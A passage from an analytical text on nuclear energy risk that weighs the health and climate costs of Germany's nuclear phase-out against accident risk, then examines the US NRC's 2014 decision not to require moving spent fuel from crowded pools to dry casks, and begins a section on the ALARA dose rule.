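In April 2011 Merkel had appointed a 17-member ethics commission, the Ethik-Kommission Sichere Energieversorgung, which included a bishop, a cardinal and the sociologist Ulrich Beck. In *Deutschlands Energiewende* (2011), the commission recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade to rule out its risks, and thought this possible because less risky alternatives existed. It argued that Fukushima had shaken trust in expert judgements of safety, and that even citizens who had never opposed nuclear power no longer wanted panels of experts to decide how to deal with the possibility of an uncontrollable accident.

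The commission's members disagreed about whether to reject nuclear power categorically or weigh its risks against those of the alternatives. They kept their positions but agreed on what to do. They said that, for ethical reasons, a reactor should run only until a less risky supply could replace it, and they judged that the eight reactors already offline met this condition. The alternatives they listed included wind, solar power and energy saving, but also fossil fuels used in a way compatible with protecting the climate. Whether the closures met the condition therefore depends on which plants replaced the reactors.

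### Working out which plants ran instead

Germany's renewable capacity more than doubled between 2010 and 2017, but its coal output barely changed. The added renewables could have displaced coal if the reactors had kept running. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, tried to estimate how much coal Germany would have burned in that case.

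They began with a simple comparison of the twelve months before and after 15 March 2011, matching hours with similar demand. Nuclear output fell by about 5 GW. Output from hard coal rose by 2 to 3 GW, from gas by about 2 GW, and from lignite, a dirtier brown coal, by about 1 GW when demand was low. This comparison can't be used over many years, because fuel prices changed and companies opened and closed plants for other reasons. It also treats all coal plants alike, although a plant near a city harms more people than one in the countryside.

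The main method predicts the output of each plant separately:

1. The researchers collected about 4.5 million hourly records of how hard each large plant was running from 2015 to 2017. They treated each border connection as a plant, so that imports count as production.
2. They trained a random forest on these records. This is a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, each of which sorts the data by a series of questions about demand, weather, fuel costs and the plant itself.
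3. They tested it on records it had not seen. It explained 61% of the variation in plants' hourly output and 93% of the variation in their yearly output.
4. They used it to estimate every plant's output from 2010 to 2017, with the reactors closed as they really were.
5. They ran it again as if the closed reactors had kept producing at 80% of capacity, which leaves less demand for other plants to meet. The difference between the two runs is the effect of the closures.

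By this method, the closures removed an average of 53.2 terawatt-hours (TWh) of nuclear electricity a year. One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours, roughly what 300,000 German homes use in a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 TWh of this, extra net imports 10.2 and gas 8.3, leaving about 6 for lignite and other fuels. Wholesale electricity prices rose by only 3.9%, so deaths from unaffordable heating, the concern in Japan, were probably a much smaller problem in Germany.

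The 80% assumption looks too high for the first eight reactors. Núñez-Mujica and colleagues' list shows that Brunsbüttel had been idle since 2007 and Krümmel since 2009. Together they made up a quarter of the capacity closed in 2011. At 80%, all eight reactors would have produced 6.7 GW and the other six would have produced 5 GW, which matches the loss in the simple comparison. If the two idle reactors had never restarted, the study overstates the lost electricity, and probably the deaths, by about a quarter.

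### From smoke to deaths and money

Jarvis and colleagues converted the extra output into fuel burned, and the fuel into emissions, mostly using each plant's reported emission rates. Sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and particles from power plants each rose by about 12%, and carbon dioxide by 36.3 million tonnes a year, or 13%. They took estimates of the harm done by each tonne of local pollution from a 2018 report by the campaign group Europe Beyond Coal, which covered some 400 large European coal plants. If a German plant wasn't among the 400, they used the estimate for the nearest plant that was.

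This gives more than 1,100 additional deaths a year. At a value of a statistical life of $7.9 million, those deaths cost $8.7 billion, over 70% of the total:

| Yearly effect of the closures | Cost ($ billion, 2017 prices) |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Climate damage, at $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide | 1.8 |
| Higher operating costs and imports | 1.6 |
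| Lower accident risk and less nuclear waste | −0.2 |
| **Total (from unrounded figures)** | **12.2** |

They checked the deaths with a second method, based on air-quality monitors near the plants. First they estimated how much pollution rises when a nearby plant produces more. Then they applied a result from ESCAPE, a study of over 350,000 Europeans, in which death rates were 7% higher for every additional 5 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air:

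extra deaths = population × death rate × (1 − 1 ÷ exp(ρ × extra pollution))

Here ρ is the natural logarithm of 1.07 divided by 5, or about 0.0135. In a population of a million where 11,000 people die each year, the formula gives about 15 extra deaths a year if fine particles rise by a tenth of a microgram per cubic metre. Nobody could pick out those deaths from the other 11,000.

The monitor method gives a mortality cost of $4.3 billion a year, equivalent to about 540 deaths. Jarvis and colleagues call the two results remarkably consistent, though one is half the other. The lower figure is probably too low, because it counts only people living within 20 km of a plant and smoke travels much farther. A range of about 400 to 1,100 deaths a year seems fair after also allowing for the idle reactors. Even 400 a year from 2011 to 2017 adds up to more than the roughly 2,100 indirect deaths linked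 to the Fukushima accident.

In the published version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) put the social cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, lower than the working paper's $12.2 billion (about €11 billion at 2017 exchange rates). Deaths from air pollution still account for most of the cost. Deschenes (2022) calls the same range "health costs" in *Out of phase*, a summary for general readers, but the journal abstract gives it as the whole social cost. The journal version extends the data to 2019 and still shows that coal and imports filled most of the gap left by nuclear power.

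### The Tennessee Valley reactors, 1985

Researchers estimated the German deaths with a model rather than observing them directly. An earlier closure in the United States allows a more direct test of whether closing reactors affects health. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American regulators examined reactors more strictly, and in 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, shut its Browns Ferry and Sequoyah plants for several years. In *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health*, Severnini (2014) compared babies born before and after the shutdowns.

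Coal replaced almost all the lost electricity, but some coal plants increased their output much more than others. According to climatechange.ie, the Paradise plant in Kentucky took on almost a quarter of the increase, and particle pollution around it rose by 27% in 18 months. Safety rules led to the closures, which had nothing to do with the health of people near Paradise, so a change in newborns there is good evidence that the smoke affected them.

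Eagle News' *Surge in coal pollution led to smaller newborns* reported that birth weight fell by about 134 grams after the shutdown, and by 5.4% in the most polluted counties. Those figures are hard to reconcile if they describe the same babies, since 134 grams is only about 4% of a typical newborn's 3.3 kg. Either would be a large effect. Low birth weight is associated with later illness and lower income, but Severnini's result doesn't include an estimate of deaths, and it depends heavily on a few counties. It supports the German estimate on the most important points: coal replaced the reactors, pollution rose where the coal was burned, and people nearby were less healthy.

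### Deaths per unit of electricity

People who defend nuclear power often rank energy sources by the deaths they cause per TWh. Most versions of the ranking go back to *Electricity generation and health*, which Markandya and Wilkinson published in *The Lancet* in 2007. Their European figures, with ranges in brackets, are:

| Source | Deaths from pollution per TWh | Deaths from accidents per TWh |
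|---|---|---|
| Lignite | 32.6 (8.2–130) | 0.12 |
| Coal | 24.5 (6.1–98) | 0.12 |
| Oil | 18.4 (4.6–74) | 0.03 |
| Biomass | 4.6 (1.2–18.5) | – |
| Gas | 2.8 (0.7–11.2) | 0.02 |
| Nuclear | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The website Our World in Data turned these figures into a popular chart. It kept the figures for fossil fuels, recalculated nuclear power at 0.03, and added about 0.04 for wind, 0.02 for solar and 1.3 for hydropower.

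Accident counts are a weak basis for some of these figures, because a single event can dominate them. The hydropower figure comes mostly from one dam failure in China in 1975. The nuclear figure counts about 430 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,300 from Fukushima, spread over some 97,000 TWh of electricity. The Chernobyl count leaves out most of the cancers that LNT would predict. A Chernobyl count of 4,000, in line with the Chernobyl Forum's "several thousand", would double the nuclear figure to about 0.07 deaths per TWh. A count of 50,000 would raise it to about 0.5, but would require adding up tiny doses across a continent, which ICRP advises against. At 0.5, nuclear power would still be far safer than coal and several times safer than gas, but it would no longer rank beside wind and solar.

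The coal figures rest on a similar assumption, that each additional microgram of particles does the same harm however clean the air already is. Someone who dismisses radiation deaths because they are calculated using LNT needs a reason to accept the coal deaths. One reason is that ESCAPE and similar studies observed higher death rates at the pollution levels Europeans breathe, whereas the evidence on radiation comes largely from much higher doses.

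The pollution data also come from European plants of the 1990s, and many plants have since fitted better filters. Yet the working paper implies about 31 deaths per TWh of hard coal by its main method and 13 by the monitor method, compared with Markandya and Wilkinson's 24.5. Better filters seem to have lowered the estimates less than one might expect, partly because researchers now attribute more deaths to each unit of pollution. The ranking is reliable for comparing coal with nuclear power, but not for choosing between nuclear power and wind, where both death rates are tiny and their order depends on how deaths are counted.

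### Later and larger estimates

Núñez-Mujica and colleagues estimate that the whole exit had caused 24,500 deaths and 950 million tonnes of additional carbon dioxide by March 2026. An earlier edition gave 19,200 deaths and 730 million tonnes. But Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2025) used hourly data in *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* and estimated 5,800 deaths and 230 million tonnes. Two people worked on both studies.

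All three estimates imply about 25 deaths per million tonnes of carbon dioxide, so they differ almost entirely in how much coal the reactors would have displaced. The campaign report assumes that nuclear output would have stayed at its 2010 level every year and that coal replaced 98% of the lost output up to 2023. Jarvis and colleagues found that coal supplied only about two-thirds of the replacement in the early years, with imports and gas supplying the rest. The oldest reactors would probably also have closed by 2026 under the 2010 plan. The preprint's estimate of 5,800 deaths is more credible and closer to what Jarvis and colleagues' yearly figures would suggest.

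The share of the toll attributable to the 2011 decision also depends on the counterfactual. Compared with the 2010 extension, the decision caused nearly all of it. But the 2000 agreement would have closed some of the old reactors within a few years anyway, so compared with that agreement, Merkel's government is responsible only for closing those reactors sooner.

### Would Germany have built as much wind and solar?

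Defenders of the exit can argue that renewables would have grown more slowly with 17 reactors still running. There is some evidence for this, since the government raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 30% to 35% after the decision. When Jarvis and colleagues assumed that the closures led to an additional 30 TWh of renewable power a year by the end of the period, the estimated yearly cost of the closures fell from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. If the saving grows in proportion, the closures would have to add nearly seven times as much renewable power to offset their whole cost.

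Germany also remained a net exporter of electricity. Energy Innovation's *A Tale of Two Countries* quotes the energy analyst Amory Lovins on the cold snap of February 2012, when Germany sent nearly 3 GW to France. These exports are good evidence against predictions of blackouts, but they don't resolve concerns about coal pollution, because Germany could have exported more or burned less coal with the reactors running.

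A different objection is that Germany's extra coal use didn't raise Europe's total carbon emissions. Power stations in the European Union need a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the EU caps the number of permits, so if German coal plants use more, someone else in Europe has to emit less. On that view the $1.8 billion of climate damage disappears, which leaves $10.4 billion. But companies held far more permits than they needed for most of the 2010s, and the EU later began cancelling part of the surplus, so some of the permits that German coal plants used might otherwise never have been used. The cap doesn't limit particles or sulphur, but if a plant elsewhere burned less coal because of the cap, it would also have emitted less of both, which would offset some of the deaths.

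### How bad an accident would have to be

The working paper values the accidents and waste avoided by the closures at only $0.2 billion a year, based on published estimates of €1 to €4 per megawatt-hour. Some opponents of nuclear power would call that far too low. Matthes (2011), in *Gesellschaftliche Aspekte einer sicheren Energieversorgung*, warned at the ethics commission's public hearing that the potential damage was several times Germany's tax revenue and more than a thousand times the financial cover that operators held.

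One can avoid arguing over the estimate by calculating the expected loss at which the closures would break even. The avoided accidents and waste would have to be worth $12.4 billion a year, or about $230 per megawatt-hour. The next table converts this into the yearly chance of an accident for two accident costs, ignoring the small cost of waste. The first is $750 billion, the top of the range that Jarvis and colleagues cite for Fukushima. The second is $3.2 trillion, about five times Germany's tax revenue in 2011.

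| Yearly cost of the closures | $750 billion accident | $3.2 trillion accident |
|---|---|---|
| Working paper, $12.4 billion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 260 |
| Published version, high (€8 billion) | 1 in 80 | 1 in 350 |
| Published version, low (€3 billion) | 1 in 220 | 1 in 940 |

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette's *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) is a fairly pessimistic study of accident rates, but even its figures imply that the chance of an accident across all of Germany's reactors was about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 5,500 a year. The closures pass a cost-benefit test only if an accident would be very expensive, the harm from coal is as low as the lowest estimate, and the chance of an accident is at least twice what the study implies. The case for the closures is even weaker if only deaths are counted. Accidents that each killed 2,100 people would have to happen every two to five years to match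 the death toll from coal.

Jarvis and colleagues make a similar calculation for 2011 to 2032 and put the total cost at $250 billion. For the exit to break even, a $750 billion accident would need a one-in-three chance of happening in that time. Their total is probably too high, because it assumes that coal would keep filling the gap at the same rate until 2032.

None of this will persuade someone who rejects nuclear power categorically, because that position doesn't depend on how likely an accident is. A very risk-averse government might also accept a steady loss to avoid a small chance of a ruinous one, as people do when they buy insurance. But people usually pay for insurance with money, while Germany's steady loss included hundreds of deaths a year, mostly among people who lived downwind of coal plants and had no say in the matter. A commission that wanted to run reactors only until something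 less risky could replace them should have asked for the coal plants to close first.

That was a real option. In 2014 Sigmar Gabriel, the minister responsible for energy, wrote to Sweden's prime minister that Germany could not quit nuclear energy and coal-fired power at the same time. The government chose to quit nuclear power first. In a 2015 survey, 81% of residents supported the nuclear phase-out.

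### The debate in 2025 and 2026

The government that took office in 2025 did not reconsider the nuclear exit. In *The Energiewende at a Crossroad*, KernD, the German nuclear industry's association, complains that the coalition agreement leaves out nuclear fission and that political attention has moved to experimental fusion reactors. In November 2026, Euronews' *Kernenergie* reported that experts were calling for a new energy policy that would include nuclear power.

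Robert Habeck, the Green economics minister who oversaw the last closures, has since acknowledged that electricity would be cheaper with nuclear power. Lassen (2026) reports in *Tidligere tysk minister indrømmer* that he would not give a clear answer on whether closing the plants was a mistake.

Meng et al. (2026), in *Rethinking energy transition strategies for the European Union amid rising energy prices*, find that delaying the end of coal can ease an immediate shortage but may add to economic costs or harm public health. Germany can no longer avoid that trade-off simply by keeping its old reactors running, because contractors are dismantling them. A return to nuclear power would increasingly mean building new plants, which would add construction costs that did not apply when comparing coal with existing reactors.

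## Spent fuel pools in the United States: a rare accident with very large losses

Cost-benefit analysis counted against many precautions in Japan and Germany, because they displaced people or led to more coal being burned to avoid a smaller risk. Moving used nuclear fuel out of crowded cooling pools would cost about $50 million per pool and harm almost nobody. It would also reduce the severity of an accident that could drive millions of Americans from their homes. In 2014 the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, decided not to require the transfer, largely because its staff had calculated that the benefits fell far short of the costs. Critics replied that the same calculation favours requiring it when the inputs are more realistic.

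### Why the pools are crowded

Spent fuel keeps producing heat after it leaves a reactor, so operators store it under more than 20 feet of water, which cools the fuel and shields workers from radiation. American pools originally held one or two reactor cores' worth of fuel, because power companies expected to send it away for reprocessing. Large-scale reprocessing never happened, and the government never opened the permanent repository it had planned for 1998. The companies therefore installed denser racks, which raised the capacity of some pools about fivefold, according to the National Academies' *Expedited Transfer of Spent Fuel from Pools to Dry Casks* (2016). When a pool fills up, they move the oldest fuel into air-cooled containers called dry casks.

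Spent fuel is cool enough to store in a cask after about five years under water. The proposal, known as expedited transfer, was to move all fuel that had been in the pools longer than that, roughly 80% of what they held, into casks. Each reactor would need 10 to 15 more casks, and the whole programme would cost about $5 billion.

The countervailing risks look small. The NRC valued the extra radiation dose to workers at about $30,000 per pool, or 15 person-rem at its rate of $2,000 per person-rem. At ICRP's risk estimate of 5% per sievert, that is less than one expected death across all 94 pools in the analysis. The cost is also unlikely to close a reactor and cause coal power to replace it. Spread over 20 years of output from a typical one-gigawatt reactor, $50 million is about 30 cents per megawatt-hour.

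### How a drained pool could burn

A zirconium alloy encases the fuel. If the pool loses its water, a fire could develop in this way:

1. An earthquake, a dropped cask or an attack cracks the pool, or the cooling fails and the water boils away.
2. The exposed fuel heats up until the zirconium reacts with steam, which produces more heat and also hydrogen.
3. In a crowded pool, enough hydrogen can collect to explode and blow out the walls and roof. Air then feeds the fire, and much of the fuel's caesium-137 escapes.
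4. In a thinned-out pool, the hydrogen stays too dilute to explode. The building remains standing and only about 1% as much caesium escapes.

Thinning out the fuel in a pool therefore makes a fire much smaller but no less likely. Partial drainage can be worse than complete drainage, because water left at the bottom of the racks stops air from rising through the fuel and cooling it.

Fukushima Daiichi came close to such a fire. Pool 4 held a full reactor core unloaded a few months earlier, and an explosion had wrecked the building around it. TEPCO pumped in water but mistakenly thought the pool was full. When workers measured the level a month after the earthquake, it had dropped from 7 metres above the fuel to about 2, as Lyman, Schoeppner and von Hippel (2017) recount in *Science*. The fuel had stayed covered only because water happened to leak in from the neighbouring reactor well.

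In *Reducing the Danger from Fires in Spent Fuel Pools* (2016), the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel and his colleague Michael Schoeppner modelled what would have happened without that leak. They estimated that a fire would have started around 9 April and forced 1.6 million people to move, even though the wind was blowing mostly out to sea. A fire on 19 March, when the wind blew towards Tokyo, would have displaced 35 million. That figure is close to a worst case, because the pool could have run dry that early only if the earthquake had cracked it.

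One of the NRC's commissioners, William Magwood, was reassured by the same events because the pools had survived a huge earthquake, a tsunami and several explosions. Their survival is good evidence that the structures are strong, but the events are less reassuring about the operators, who went weeks without knowing how much water was in the pool.

### The safety-goal screen

After Fukushima, NRC staff studied how a severe earthquake would affect a spent fuel pool at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. They extended the analysis to the rest of the country in COMSECY-13-0030, a paper for the commissioners. Under the NRC's "backfit rule", the agency may impose a new requirement on an existing plant only if the requirement substantially improves safety and its benefits exceed its costs. Measures that the commissioners consider necessary for "adequate protection" of the public are exempt from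 this test, but they did not think this measure was necessary for that purpose.

The staff first checked whether the improvement would be substantial, using safety goals that the NRC adopted in 1986. Under these goals, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of sudden death in an accident or to their risk of dying of cancer. About 0.2% of Americans die of cancer each year, so the cancer limit is 2 in a million a year. For people within 10 miles of a plant, the staff calculated a cancer risk from pool fires of 0.015 in a million, under 1% of the limit. They expected no early deaths.

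These risks are so low partly because the staff assumed that the authorities would move the neighbours away and keep them away until their homes were fit to live in. The goals put no limit on how many people lose their homes. Von Hippel and Schoeppner worked out how much the cancer goal would therefore allow:

- After a large fire, a person living within 10 miles would have an average 0.044% chance of dying of cancer from the radiation.
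- Dividing 2 in a million by 0.044% gives one fire every 220 years, so a plant that has fires less often than that meets the goal.
- The United States had 61 nuclear plants. They could have a fire somewhere in the country about every four years and still all meet the goal.

A test that would allow millions of people to be displaced every four years can't show that preventing such displacement is a minor improvement. In the 1980s the NRC considered adding a goal for harm to society as a whole, but rejected it.

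### The cost-benefit calculation

Failing the screen would normally have ended the matter, but the staff still compared costs and benefits to inform the commissioners. The figures below are for the 31 pools at reactors similar to Fukushima's and come mostly from the NRC's *Correction Notice* (2013).

1. **Frequency.** An earthquake that shakes the ground at about 0.7 times the force of gravity has a yearly chance of 16.5 in a million. The staff assumed a 10% chance that it would make the pool leak and an 8% chance that the fuel would then be hot enough to burn, which gives 0.13 fires in a million years. A stronger earthquake adds 4.9, on the assumption that it always causes a fire. Dropped casks and other failures add 0.4. The total is about 5.5 in a million, or one fire per pool every 180,000 years.
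2. **Dose.** Allowing for that frequency, thinning one pool averts an expected 1,740 person-rem within 50 miles of the plant. At ICRP's coefficient, that is 0.9 expected deaths.
3. **Value of the dose.** At $2,000 per person-rem, a figure dating from 1995, this is worth $3.5 million. Discounting at 7% a year reduces it to $1.6 million.
4. **Property.** Avoided losses of property within 50 miles add $5.4 million.
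5. **Result.** The benefits total $7 million per pool and the casks cost $52 million.

For the country as a whole, the benefits were about 13% of the costs. In May 2014 the commissioners voted 4–1 to accept the staff's recommendation (Dillon 2014, *NRC Decides Against Expedited Transfer of SNF to Dry Casks*). The formal decision ended general studies of whether to require the transfer (Bavol 2014, *Staff Requirements*).

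The chairman, Allison Macfarlane, cast the dissenting vote. She doubted that the industry could move so much fuel within five years and didn't ask for an immediate order. But she wanted the staff to study slower transfers and other ways to arrange the fuel. In her written vote, *Chairman Macfarlane's Comments on COMSECY-13-0030*, she argued that "events with potentially significant consequences will always be a policy matter".

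One very cheap alternative was to surround each hot fuel assembly with eight cooler ones, which absorb some of its heat, instead of the four that operators already use. In one simulation of a drained pool, fuel arranged with four cooler assemblies around each hot one caught fire after 40 hours and released 42% of the caesium. With eight, nothing escaped in the first 72 hours. The commissioners told the staff to inform plant owners of the possible benefit, but did not require the change.

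### How the answer changes with the assumptions

The 50-mile cut-off matters more than any other assumption the staff tested. They estimated that 84% of the people who would have to move after a large fire at Peach Bottom lived more than 50 miles away. Including people beyond that distance raises the averted dose from 1,740 to 11,120 person-rem per pool, and the expected deaths averted from 0.9 to 5.6. The casks would then cost about $9 million per death averted, which is close to an ordinary value of a statistical life even before counting averted property losses. Some of those deaths are calculated by adding up small doses across large populations, which ICRP warns against, but the property losses beyond 50 miles don't depend on that calculation.

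The National Academies calculated that removing the cut-off and valuing a person-rem at $4,000 raises the benefits from 13% to about 80% of the costs. The benefits then exceed the costs for some groups of pools. The staff had tested both changes in sensitivity analyses but based their recommendation on the original figures.

Von Hippel and Schoeppner questioned several other inputs:

- **Discounting.** The 7% rate is meant to reflect what power companies could earn by investing the money elsewhere. Without discounting, and with the two changes above, the benefits come to about $70 million per pool.
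- **Who has to leave.** The Environmental Protection Agency's first-year trigger for relocation, 2 rem, applies to the dose a person would receive outdoors. In the Peach Bottom study, the staff assumed that buildings would block 82% of the radiation, so people left only where the outdoor dose exceeded 11 rem. Using the agency's advice roughly triples the evacuated area.
- **When they return.** The staff assumed that nearly everyone could go home within a year. Some Fukushima evacuees were only beginning to return after six years.
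- **Compensation.** The staff's figures imply a loss of $76,000 per displaced person. Japan had approved $650,000 per person under evacuation orders, although less than half of that went to those people directly.
- **Other reactors.** The staff assumed that only the damaged plant would close. After Fukushima, Japan closed every reactor it had.

The staff also used a model in which fallout travels in a straight line and the weather is the same everywhere. Von Hippel and Schoeppner used weather records for twelve dates in 2015, and their results imply that a large fire at Peach Bottom would displace about 15 million people on average. The staff's average for all American pools was 3.5 million. Part of the gap arises because unusually many people live near Peach Bottom.

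In a second paper, *Economic Losses From a Fire in a Dense-Packed U.S. Spent Fuel Pool* (2017), von Hippel and Schoeppner calculated that thinning a pool would avoid about $2 trillion of losses if the pool caught fire. They counted damage beyond 50 miles, used the stricter relocation threshold and assumed clean-up would take at least four years. Evidence from Chernobyl and Fukushima suggests that governments relocate too many people, so relocating fewer might cost much less. But the NRC has to plan for what a government would probably do, and the Soviet and Japanese governments both moved people at similar levels of contamination.

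The NRC's defenders instead point to how rare such an accident would be. Magwood noted that the staff had made assumptions so conservative that the agency's own expert advisers called them unrealistic. For example, at reactors like Fukushima's, the staff assumed that the stronger earthquake would always crack the pool and start a fire. Adams (2014) also argued that the pools are strong in *Spent fuel pool fire risk goes to zero*, a post for the American Nuclear Society.

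The next table combines the two disputes to show the undiscounted expected benefit of thinning one pool over 21 years, the average time left on reactor licences. The columns use the staff's low, central and high frequencies. The first row uses the damage figure that the Union of Concerned Scientists attributes to the NRC, and the second uses the staff's figure with the two sensitivity changes. The casks cost about $50 million.

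| Damage from one fire | Low: 0.7 in a million a year | Central: about 5 in a million | High: 29 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $125 billion | $2 million | $13 million | $75 million |
| $700 billion | $11 million | $70 million | $420 million |
| $2 trillion | $31 million | $200 million | $1,200 million |

Discounting at 7% would cut these benefits by roughly half. If the damage would be $700 billion, whether thinning is worth its cost at the central frequency therefore depends on the discount rate. At $2 trillion, thinning is worth its cost at the central frequency with or without discounting, but not at the low frequency. An analyst unsure of the frequency should average across the columns, and the high estimate raises that average a lot because it is so much larger than the others. If the damage would be anywhere near $2 trillion, thinning is probably worth the money.

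Lyman and colleagues reach the same conclusion more firmly. They attribute the NRC's decision partly to pressure from the industry and Congress, and cite a senator who boasted of threatening to cut the agency's budget by a third. Such pressure may explain the NRC's choice of assumptions, but the case against those assumptions doesn't depend on it. Lyman and colleagues also note that American law caps the industry's liability for an accident at $13.6 billion, so plant owners have little financial reason to prevent a trillion-dollar loss.

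The National Academies took a more cautious position, though von Hippel sat on the committee. They called the staff's work valuable but said it wasn't a full risk assessment, because it left out sabotage, the risks of dry casks and much of the uncertainty. They recommended a new assessment and left it to the NRC to decide whether the fuel should be moved.

### Where accident frequencies come from

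Engineers usually use fault trees and event trees to estimate the frequency of a severe accident. In a fault tree, they start with a failure, such as the loss of cooling, and work back through the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. In an event tree, they start with a cause and work forward, as the NRC staff did from an earthquake to a leak to a fire. In both, they multiply the probabilities of events that must all happen and add the probabilities of separate routes to the same result.

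Suppose a pool loses its cooling only if two pumps both fail, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a flood that disables both pumps, the total chance is about 11 in 10,000. An analyst who leaves out the flood will underestimate the risk by a factor of about 11, however carefully the company has tested the pumps. At Fukushima, one tsunami knocked out nearly all the cooling and emergency systems of four reactors.

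The other method is to count accidents. Five large power reactors have suffered severe meltdowns (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, or about one per 7,000 if Fukushima counts as a single accident. Fault-tree estimates for existing reactors are typically lower, between one per 10,000 and one per 100,000 reactor-years.

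The two methods give different figures partly because fault trees leave out causes that nobody thought of and account poorly for shared causes and bad management. But the historical record is also flawed, because it contains very few accidents, includes a Soviet design that Western countries never used, and reflects some faults that operators have since fixed. The true figure for a modern, well-run reactor is probably between the two.

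The record is even less informative about pool fires, because there has never been one. If such fires happened once in 7,000 pool-years, about 20,000 pool-years of experience would probably have included at least one. The record therefore rules out much higher frequencies, but the NRC's central estimate is about 30 times lower, which is too low to check by counting fires.

Earlier estimates give some reason for doubt. In 1975 the NRC published the *Reactor Safety Study*, the first systematic attempt to calculate the chances of reactor accidents. The study claimed that its probabilities for the worst accidents were accurate to within a factor of five, but reviewers found that it had arbitrarily shrunk some uncertainties by orders of magnitude. The NRC later said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. The study also dismissed releases from spent fuel as small compared with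 those from a melted core, but by 2013 NRC staff estimated that an average pool fire would release almost 20 times as much caesium-137 as Chernobyl.

### Allowing for errors in the model

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's *Probing the Improbable* (2010) offers a simple way to include the chance that a risk calculation is itself mistaken:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

- **X** is the accident.
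- **A** means that the argument behind the calculation is sound.
- **P(X | A)** is the probability that the analysts calculated.
- **P(X | not A)** is the probability of the accident if their argument is flawed.

Suppose the calculated chance of a pool fire is 4 in a million a year, but there is a 10% chance that the model has a serious flaw and the real frequency is 1 in 10,000. The 90% chance that the model is sound contributes 3.6 in a million to the overall chance of a fire, and the 10% chance that it is flawed contributes 10 in a million. The total is 13.6 in a million, over three times the calculated figure, and nearly three-quarters of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. If engineers improved the pools until the calculated chance was 4 in a billion, the overall chance would still be about 10 in a million, unless they also had more reason to trust the model.

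The calculated frequency of 4 in a million can overstate the real frequency by at most 4 in a million but can understate it by far more, so overestimates can't balance out underestimates.

This correction raises the benefits in the staff's original figures from $7 million to about $24 million per pool, still less than half the cost. It raises the Academies' estimate of the benefits from 80% of the cost to well over twice the cost. The correction alone therefore wouldn't have reversed the decision, but together with the 50-mile change it would have.

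Both new numbers are guesses, so someone determined to ban a technology could use the formula to inflate any small risk. For pool fires, the historical record limits the second number to about 1 in 7,000, and there is specific evidence for the first. The NRC staff left an important cause out of their model, and using conservative values for the causes they included doesn't account for it.

The staff excluded terrorism on the grounds that existing security rules deal with it. The Academies called this inconsistent, because the staff did consider that operators might fail to refill a leaking pool, even though other rules require them to be able to do so. An attacker could also choose the weeks when the fuel is hottest, whereas the timing of an earthquake is random.

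The staff may also have underestimated the danger of slow evaporation. In the Peach Bottom study, they ruled out a pool boiling dry because it would take more than 72 hours, and they did not think it credible that nobody would regain control by then. The national analysis did count cooling failures and water losses from causes other than earthquakes or dropped casks, but put their combined frequency at only about one in 4 million a year. Yet in 2011 the operators at Fukushima misjudged the water level in pool 4 for almost a month.

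### Filtered vents

In 2012 the staff had recommended a different safety measure, filtered vents, for American reactors of the Fukushima type, which have small containments, even though the measurable benefits fell short of the cost. If pressure builds up inside a containment during an accident, operators may have to release gas to keep it from bursting. A filtered vent removes most of the radioactive material from that gas first. The staff argued that factors they couldn't express in money justified the expense, especially the value of having several independent barriers against a release. Most European power reactors already had such filters.

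The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group, wrote that relying on such factors would set "a serious negative precedent". In 2013 the commissioners rejected the recommendation 3–2. One commissioner in the majority wrote that it would make the backfit rule essentially meaningless. The commission ordered sturdier vents without filters, and in 2015 it dropped a proposed rule on filtering.

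The majority had a point, because plant owners can't predict what they will have to build if officials can override any calculation by citing considerations they haven't measured. But an unmeasured benefit isn't zero, and the pool decision shows how much a calculation can leave out. Macfarlane complained that the staff had examined such factors systematically for the vents but had only touched on them for the pools. In both cases, it would have been better to estimate the missing harms roughly and include them with wide margins of error.

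### The position in 2026

Both refusals appear to stand, so power companies may thin out the fuel in their pools or fit filters, but the NRC doesn't require them to. In July 2026 the agency proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, which *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes as possibly the most consequential in a generation.

The same month, a federal appeals court upheld the NRC's use of a generic review of severe accidents when it renews reactor licences (Patel, 2026, *Federal Court Upholds NRC’s Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals*). Renewals strengthen the case for thinning the pools. Von Hippel and Schoeppner used the staff's frequencies to estimate a 1% chance of a pool fire somewhere in the country over the reactors' remaining licensed lives. Extending those lives from 60 to 80 years would double that chance,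 and each cask would protect against a fire for about twice as long.

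## The American rule to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable

NRC staff valued each person-rem of radiation at $2,000 when they calculated that thinning out spent fuel pools would cost more than it was worth. Nuclear plants, hospitals and laboratories routinely make similar comparisons. For about fifty years, American rules have required them to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when doses are already far below the legal limit. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to abolish this requirement, arguing that it had led licence holders to spend too much on avoiding very small doses.

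### From "practicable" to a formula

In 1959 ICRP recommended keeping doses "as low as practicable", which could mean doing anything technically possible. It later replaced "practicable" with "reasonably achievable". In Publication 26 (1977), it set out a way to calculate what is reasonable, starting from the net benefit of an activity that exposes people to radiation:

B = V − (P + X + Y)

- **B** is the net benefit.
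- **V** is the gross benefit, such as the value of the electricity.
- **P** is the cost of production without any radiation protection.
- **X** is the cost of protection.
- **Y** is the money value of the harm that the remaining radiation does.

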